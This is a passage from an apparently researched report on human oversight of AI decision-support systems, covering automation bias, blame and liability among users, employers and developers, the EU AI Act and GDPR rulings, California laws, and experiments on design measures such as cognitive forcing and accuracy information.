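So the Patriot case only partly fits Elish's idea. The recommended reprimand and a general's early complaint about operators' "lack of vigilance" fit it best. Most of the official findings focused on the software, the rules and the training rather than the crews. Hawley traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

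The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would also give them more of the responsibility. But Hawley, like Bainbridge, doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If so, having a crew gives people someone to blame but doesn't make the system much safer.

### One option or six

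Elish and the inquiries judged responsibility from outside. Faas and colleagues asked how responsible people feel when software limits what they can do.

The 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone met a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It removed the least suitable actions and, in the first nine videos, always left the right one. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

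People with one available action chose faster and were correct more often than any other group. They also felt that they were less responsible for the crash, had done less to cause it, and knew less about it. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy or how responsible people felt. Perhaps the AI was removing actions that few people would have chosen.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers could leave a token choice to keep someone formally responsible. The option to reject every action was a token choice because it could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

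No action would have prevented the crash in the final video, so having six options instead of one did not make people any more able to avert it. If the ratings concerned only that crash, the people with six options felt responsible for something outside their control because they seemed to have a choice. In that case, feeling responsible is poor evidence that someone was responsible.

Another possible explanation is that participants had earlier crashes in mind when they rated their responsibility after the tenth video. Groups with more options made more mistakes in the first nine videos, and so had probably crashed more drones through their own choices. The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer options from the effect of having made fewer mistakes.

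The participants also held the AI and its developer partly responsible. The paper's abstract reports that the restrictions did not change these ratings, but its results include a significant difference in the AI's rating between the groups with one and six options. When people assign part of the blame to the AI, no person has to answer for that part. Faas and colleagues object to blaming the AI at all, since most philosophers hold that only beings that can understand and answer for what they do are morally responsible.

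### Does accountability make people check?

One reason to hold people accountable is that it may make them more careful, but the evidence suggests this depends on what they must answer for.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for a narrower goal, such as response speed, did not reduce these errors, plausibly because someone who must justify their speed has a reason to skip checking the aid.

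A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Professionals may respond differently to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline-style cockpit crews had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. Imposing accountability may have added little because pilots already risk their licences and their lives at work. The second finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

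Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people made worse decisions when they anticipated a third party's preferences. If a department head bought an AI program and admires it, a doctor who must answer to that person can play safe by agreeing with the program. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that there is little research on the subject.

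### How jurors judge a missed finding

For many American doctors, a jury's judgment matters most. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the bleed, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

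| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors assigned more blame when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Bernstein calls this extra blame an "AI penalty". Jurors were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate.

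The jurors may have had a point, because a radiologist who overlooks a bleed after a warning had a better chance to notice it, which makes the epistemic condition easier to meet. But how much the warning should count depends on how often such warnings are false. In the mammography example at the start of this report, about 94 of every 100 exams with the top score came from women without cancer. A radiologist who dismissed most of those scores would usually be right, but a jury would hear only about a case in which she was wrong.

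Jurors judge a missed abnormality with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out the abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the professional who missed it. An AI's mark points out the abnormality in advance. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of these marks on the stored images, so lawyers may not have to find the abnormality themselves.

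Jurors also consider how the radiologist worked. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team with nearly 300 mock jurors, an AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist still judged the scan normal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors were responding to signs of care. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes time, which each practice will have to weigh against the lower risk.

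### Following the AI to avoid blame

Similar results appear outside radiology. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before the patient came to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors as well as the general public because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

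In the story, a cancer patient receives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the AI has recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
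|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a typo.) Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. Among German doctors, agreement mattered most when the dose was unusual. The effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so most raters probably thought even the lowest-rated decision was defensible.

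Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject good but unconventional AI advice for fear of a lawsuit. These results suggest that this fear may instead push doctors to follow the AI, because its advice can help defend a doctor who followed it and can be used as evidence against one who overruled it.

Suppose an AI flags a mark on a mammogram that a radiologist is 99% sure is harmless. Recalling the woman has almost no downside for the radiologist. If she dismisses the mark, there is a 1% chance that she misses a cancer, and a jury would be unusually willing to blame her for it. If she recalls every such woman, 99 will be healthy for each one with cancer. That policy may or may not be good for patients, but she has chosen it to protect herself. As described earlier in this report, users who consider only their own time check advice too little. Considering only their own legal risk may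 also lead them to follow it too much.

A missed cancer is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless recall, so fear of blame pushes doctors to follow an AI's warnings more than its all-clears. This pressure may be weaker in practice than in these experiments. The participants read a short account online, without hearing from lawyers or rival experts or deliberating as a jury, and they considered only cases in which someone had already come to harm.

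### User, employer and developer

If the person using the AI should not carry all the responsibility, their employer or the company that built the system must carry some of it. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

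The case for holding the doctor responsible is that she sees the patient, can have information that the program lacks, and is often the last person who can stop a mistake. The experiments with students also suggest that holding people accountable for accuracy makes them check the advice. But this case weakens as the advice gets harder to verify. Fear of a lawsuit can't help a doctor judge a recommendation that she has no way to test, and she may agree with the program to protect herself.

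An employer has more control over the conditions of the decision. A hospital chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour. It can also compare the program's results across thousands of patients, whereas one radiologist might see too few cancers to notice a pattern. The Army held a similar position in the Patriot case. But a hospital may know little about the product, and may be no better able than its radiologists to explain one of Transpara's scores. A liable employer might also protect itself by ordering staff to follow every warning, which would make its radiologists less useful.

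The developer knows most about the training data and the tests, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. It can also spread the cost of compensation across customers through the product's price. But the developer never sees the patient and cannot control how a hospital uses the program. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, on the law in the UK and Ireland, says that developers might be expected to be liable for flaws in their software, but that courts have seemed reluctant to hold them liable. Developers may also protect themselves at the user's expense. For example, a company that must pay for missed cancers but not for false alarms has a reason to make its program mark more spots, which radiologists would then have to check.

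Dividing responsibility among the three seems fair, since each controls something the others do not. The usual objection is that each can then blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and Elish notes that she used the Therac-25 as an example. The Patriot findings show the same risk. Investigators found faults in the software, the training and the rules of engagement, yet the only individual penalty Hawley mentions is a reprimand they proposed for an officer on duty that night.

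Responsibility is easier to share if each party answers for a particular task rather than for a percentage of the harm. Suppose a program gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, and the hospital's rules send low-scoring exams to a single radiologist, who misses it. The radiologist can answer for how she read the image, the hospital for its decision to use one reader, and the developer for what it knew about the cancers its program tends to miss. Each could have known about their own part and done something about it.

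Some failures would still fall outside any one party's task. Even when the program works as advertised and the workload is normal, a competent radiologist may search less carefully because the program is usually right. Elish describes the same gap in aviation, where regulators certify an autopilot as software although in practice it works with a crew. The employer is the best candidate to answer for such failures, because it alone brings the program, the staff and the working conditions together. It could do so only if the developer had to tell it about the program's weaknesses and staff could report problems without being blamed first.

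The law can also separate compensation from blame. It could require one party, probably the hospital or the developer, to pay an injured patient without proof of fault, and let that party recover money from the others afterwards. The patient would not have to work out which of three organisations made the mistake. But if the insurer simply paid each claim, it might never become clear why the radiologist and the program both missed the cancer.

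## Can a legal duty of human oversight secure accountability?

Some legislators have tried to settle part of the question in advance by requiring a competent person to oversee an AI system or review its output. The most detailed law of this kind is the EU AI Act of 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a European hospital buys Transpara, ScreenPoint Medical is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

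### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, and AI in these products is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale.

*Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86* of the EU AI Act set out the duties that matter most for decision support.

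| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and identify any measures the deployer should take |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and keep its logs |
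| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an affected person what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate and, "when appropriate", to give its performance for particular groups of people and information about its training data. A radiologist who wonders whether to discount Transpara's marks for a patient with breast implants might find the answer in the instructions. But the provider has some room to decide what is appropriate, and only has to cover the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable".

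Article 14 requires the provider to enable an overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

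The AI Act requires the provider only to enable the overseer to be aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the uneven division of responsibility between provider and deployer. The deployer controls much of what produces the bias, including the workload and the consequences of disagreeing with the system. Awareness is also a weak safeguard by itself, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

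Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for some of those working conditions, but it does not define "necessary" support or say how long an overseer should have for each case. A hospital that allowed thirty seconds per scan could claim to comply if its radiologists were qualified and free to disagree with the AI. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to produce an organisational chart as evidence of oversight.

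All these duties fall on organisations, which is better than holding the radiologist responsible for everything. But the four articles don't prevent an employer or a court from blaming her as well.

### The 2026 postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk duties on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

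Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For software such as Transpara, the length of this exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The Commission can also limit the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices and some other products, where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

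The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that the Omnibus left the general starting date unchanged. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that supply this definition, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before December 2027. The right also covers only the uses in Annex III, so it would not normally help a woman whose radiologist missed a cancer after a medical device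 gave a low score.

### When a score counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that no person makes. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

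The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It told her the score and the general method but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

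The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

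This test depends mainly on how people use a score and little on who formally signs the decision. That makes it harder to evade than a simple requirement for a human in the process, but it can cause a problem for accurate systems. A loan officer who can't tell an accurate system's good scores from its bad ones does best to follow them all, and doing so makes the score the decision under this test. The judgment doesn't specify what share of scores a lender must follow before it "draws strongly" on them.

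### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such a person can find out. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but she and the company disagreed about what that meant.

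The court said that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two fewer late payments.

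An explanation of this kind lets her check whether the late payments were really hers. It doesn't show how well late payments predict whether someone will repay, or whether the model treats some groups unfairly. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

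Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR right because it applies even when a person has genuinely made the decision on the basis of the AI's output. It is narrower because it covers only listed high-risk uses and does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to have limited practical effect because of these limits. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. However, the deployer has to provide the explanation and, like the lenders that used SCHUFA's credit scores, may not know enough to give a useful one.

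### Two American rules

The US exempts some clinical decision support software from medical device rules, partly on the condition that a professional can independently review the basis of its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and tell the user when information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time for such a review.

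The exemption rewards developers for making software that clinicians can check. But a doctor who could review the basis of a recommendation may still accept it without doing so, much as people in the vehicle experiments tended to accept the better program's rare mistakes. An exemption based on the opportunity to check therefore needs some other protection for when users don't check.

California has instead regulated what employers do with AI output. Its No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker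 must also receive a written notice that names someone to contact.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software flags an employee as chronically absent based on his timecards. A human reviewer checks his personnel file, discovers that he was on legally protected leave, and rejects the output. Human review is most useful in cases like this, where the reviewer can consult information that the software did not have.

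However, the law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would see the same absences and might approve the dismissal, which would add little to the software's finding. An earlier version of the bill was stricter and required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used the output to assist a decision, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 947*. The final law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer might avoid the duty by claiming that the software was one factor among several.

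Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some banned decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required officials to have discretion to override the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on officials reliably recognizing when an algorithm is wrong, which people have not shown they can do. When officials override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

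His second criticism is that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a program that flags many honest claimants for fraud. Critics object, and the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the caseworkers have three minutes per case and approve nearly everything, the review makes the program easier to defend without making it much safer. The caseworker also becomes a convenient person to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

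Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The experiments support Green's first criticism as a warning about what to expect by default, but they don't show that people can never oversee AI well. People often noticed errors when they could compare the advice with separate information, and physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw independent ratings of each recommendation. Testing his second criticism requires a different kind of evidence, about whether agencies would abandon bad systems if they could not point to a human reviewer. Some might instead automate the decision completely.

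### Contesting a decision

One reply is that human reviewers can do more than catch errors. Someone who has lost a benefit or a job may have a claim to be heard by a person who can understand their objection, answer it and change the result. Many people regard such a hearing as part of treating someone with dignity, even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. The argument is strong for dismissals and parole, and weaker for routine decisions that are easy to reverse. It also requires a reviewer who listens. When a caseworker approves every flag, claimants get no more respect than they would if the program decided alone, and they are misled about who decided.

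Contesting a decision can also improve accuracy. A monitor has to find rare errors in a long series of cases, with nothing to prompt a closer look. A person who hears an appeal has fewer cases, a specific complaint and often new evidence, such as the record of protected leave. People can plausibly judge appeals much better than they can monitor, although none of the experiments described so far tested this directly.

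Appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose 1,000 people lose a benefit and 50 of those decisions are wrong. If 10 of those 50 people appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of their errors, eight get their benefit back and 42 do not. Notices and explanations matter because people who don't know that an AI was involved, or why it counted against them, have less reason to appeal. A right to appeal is therefore a poor substitute for a reliable system, but it does make someone answer to the person affected.

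### Conditions for effective oversight

A second reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The first two conditions closely resemble the causal and epistemic conditions for moral responsibility, so making oversight effective should also make it fairer to hold the overseer responsible.

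Sterz and colleagues find much of this in Article 14. The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to power and self-control, and understanding the system corresponds to access to information. But nothing in Article 14 corresponds to fitting intentions. A radiologist who recalls women mainly to avoid lawsuits could still meet the other three conditions.

These conditions require time, authority and training. An overseer who has two minutes for a ten-minute check lacks real access to the information, even if the display shows all of it. An overseer who must justify every override to a manager, but never an agreement, has less authority in practice than under the written procedure. Training helps only if it teaches people to recognise the particular system's mistakes.

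Much of Green's argument survives this reply, since both hold that appointing an overseer achieves little without the right conditions. The remaining dispute is mainly about who has to prove that those conditions hold, and when. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a strict regulator could demand test evidence before the system goes on sale, while a lenient one could accept a stop button and a training certificate.

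### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out whether an organisation meets a human oversight requirement. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that the overseer has had training, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and quick, and two auditors would probably reach the same result. But an organisation could pass every item on the checklist even if the overseer misses most of the system's errors.

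The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system and researchers count how many wrong outputs the overseers catch and how often they override correct ones. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires people trained to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

A test of how well overseers catch errors may have to be large. Suppose an auditor expects them to catch about 80% of a system's errors and wants to measure this to within ten percentage points. The test needs roughly 60 errors. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the overseers must review about 1,200 cases for which the auditor knows the right answer. In breast screening, suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the program misses a tenth of the cancers. The auditor would then need about 100,000 mammograms to find 60 missed cancers. Planting known errors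 among the cases would greatly reduce the number of cases needed, although planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

Langer and colleagues also ask how often an organisation should repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, using an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a bad arrangement can still clearly pass a checklist, so regulators would probably also need to run experiments at some organisations that pass.

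Some requirements have no agreed measure. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, and it is hard to determine whether an overseer "remains aware" of a bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Small companies may also give up on a useful system if they can't tell what the law requires.

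Records from ordinary use could provide some evidence with little extra work. If a hospital's logs show that its overseers approved 5,000 recommendations in a row after four seconds each, an auditor can reasonably doubt that they were checking. A higher rate of overrides would be harder to interpret, since people may reject good advice as well as bad. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A cancer that a program and a radiologist both miss may come to light only at the next screening round, a year or more later. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the record before anyone knew of the error.

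## Which design measures help, and what do they cost?

The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it leaves the design of the screen and the working day to providers and employers, who have many measures to choose from. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides measures against overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people understand how reliable the system is. Other measures save effort or make it clearer who decided what. Nearly all these measures have a drawback, usually the extra time they take, and researchers have tested few of them on professionals at work.

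### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they reason about the case instead of answering out of habit. Doctors used it before AI, through checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and requirements to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead act on a general view of the AI's competence.

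The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw the suggestions at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions, or had to click a button to see them. The table combines these last three versions as "forcing".

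| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also brought no overall gain, apparently because people rejected a little more good advice, which was three times as common as bad advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with forcing.

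The three forcing versions did not differ significantly in this experiment, but they would take different amounts of staff time in a hospital. A 30-second wait on each of 200 mammograms adds up to 100 minutes, although a radiologist could spend some of that time reading the images. Making her record a judgement first adds little work if she would have formed one anyway. It also leaves a record of what she thought before the program could influence her.

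Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but not as more difficult. They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), which could be chance. The clearer finding is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That may partly reflect differences between people rather than between designs, because someone who readily trusts a program will probably both like it and follow it.

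If users do dislike forcing, they may stop using the system or find a way around the delay. A commentator in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) suggests that doctors and judges may tolerate friction that consumers would not. This is plausible, but a doctor who faces the same delay two hundred times a day may be less patient than a study participant who faces it a dozen times.

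The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, 11% of people with high need for cognition got both the ingredient and its replacement right with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved substantially at the easier step of finding the ingredient (by 21 and 17 points, respectively).

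### Later tests of forcing

Later studies are less encouraging. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on people reviewing a language model's work. Some models plan their steps before writing a document. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the hidden assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second group considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

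People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that looking for assumptions is better than no forcing. Neither exercise measurably increased reported mental load. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another sign that users' opinions are a poor way to choose between designs.

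In the paper's unadjusted results, people who looked for assumptions had the highest accuracy of the four groups. But in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, their odds of judging the work correctly were less than half the control group's. The model also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones, which is the opposite of the unadjusted results. Right and wrong answers may have been coded the wrong way round in the model, in which case its results would support the assumption questions. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence for using them.

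### Explaining less, or explaining the alternative

A partial explanation leaves part of the reasoning to the user. For example, a program that recommends a route might show the lengths of some roads and let the user work out the rest. This is meant to help users notice flawed reasoning, because they have to complete it themselves.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two tests of this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they were least likely to accept them with a full explanation. People with a high need for cognition again gained more.

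Given this result, a designer who can give a full explanation would do better to give it than a partial one. The tasks may have favoured full explanations, because anyone can check the length of a path once the numbers are on the screen. A partial explanation might do better in a task where the full one takes ten minutes to read, but these experiments don't show that.

Contrastive explanations give the reason for choosing one option over a plausible alternative. For example, a mammography program might rate a distortion as more likely to be a tumour than a scar, and display its growth since the last screening as the reason. The radiologist can then check that growth against the earlier image. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which contrastive explanations reduced overreliance.

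Some designs show users reasons against the system's own advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which these counter-explanations reduced overreliance more than explanations supporting the advice did. However, if the advice is right in 87 of 100 choices between two options, the counter-explanation supports the wrong answer in those 87. Users who find it persuasive will reject a lot of good advice. The paper proposes showing counter-explanations only when a user's trust is high, in the hope of reducing overreliance without an equal rise in wrongly rejected advice. The software would then have to estimate trust, which is a poor guide to what people do.

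In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza ask whether an AI could show clinicians what to consider instead of recommending what to do. A doctor might see the case for pneumonia beside the case for heart failure, with no verdict. She would have to reach her own conclusion, which protects her judgement but takes longer. This design also withholds useful information if the AI is much better than she is at telling the two conditions apart.

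Links to sources also let people check an AI's suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But a supporting citation often persuaded the physicians described earlier to abandon a right answer. Sources probably help most when the user can open the relevant passage and compare it with the claim in a few seconds.

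### Telling people where the system is strong and weak

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which cases need a closer look. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested more specific information with 272 online participants, who judged from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

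To describe the AI's weaknesses, the researchers trained a simpler model on its mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by features such as age and education and calculated how often the AI was right about each group. One set of participants saw this figure beside every recommendation, labelled as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
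| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, a small case of complementarity. Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time added almost nothing, which makes sense because that figure is the same for every case. The researchers suggest that the figure for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence rating did, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

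Any of three differences might explain why confidence ratings helped here but had no detectable effect in the ship experiment. The participants here could judge incomes almost as well as the AI, so their own judgment was a good alternative when its confidence was low. They also received feedback after each case and did not have to answer within eight seconds.

A description of the system's weaknesses can itself be wrong and mislead people. For half of the cases where the AI erred, the researchers deliberately chose examples with a reassuringly high figure. In those cases, people who saw the figure were more likely to accept the wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. When the figure was low, they were less likely to accept it. The second model was right only 66% of the time about whether the first had erred, so a designer who used it would be adding another source of error.

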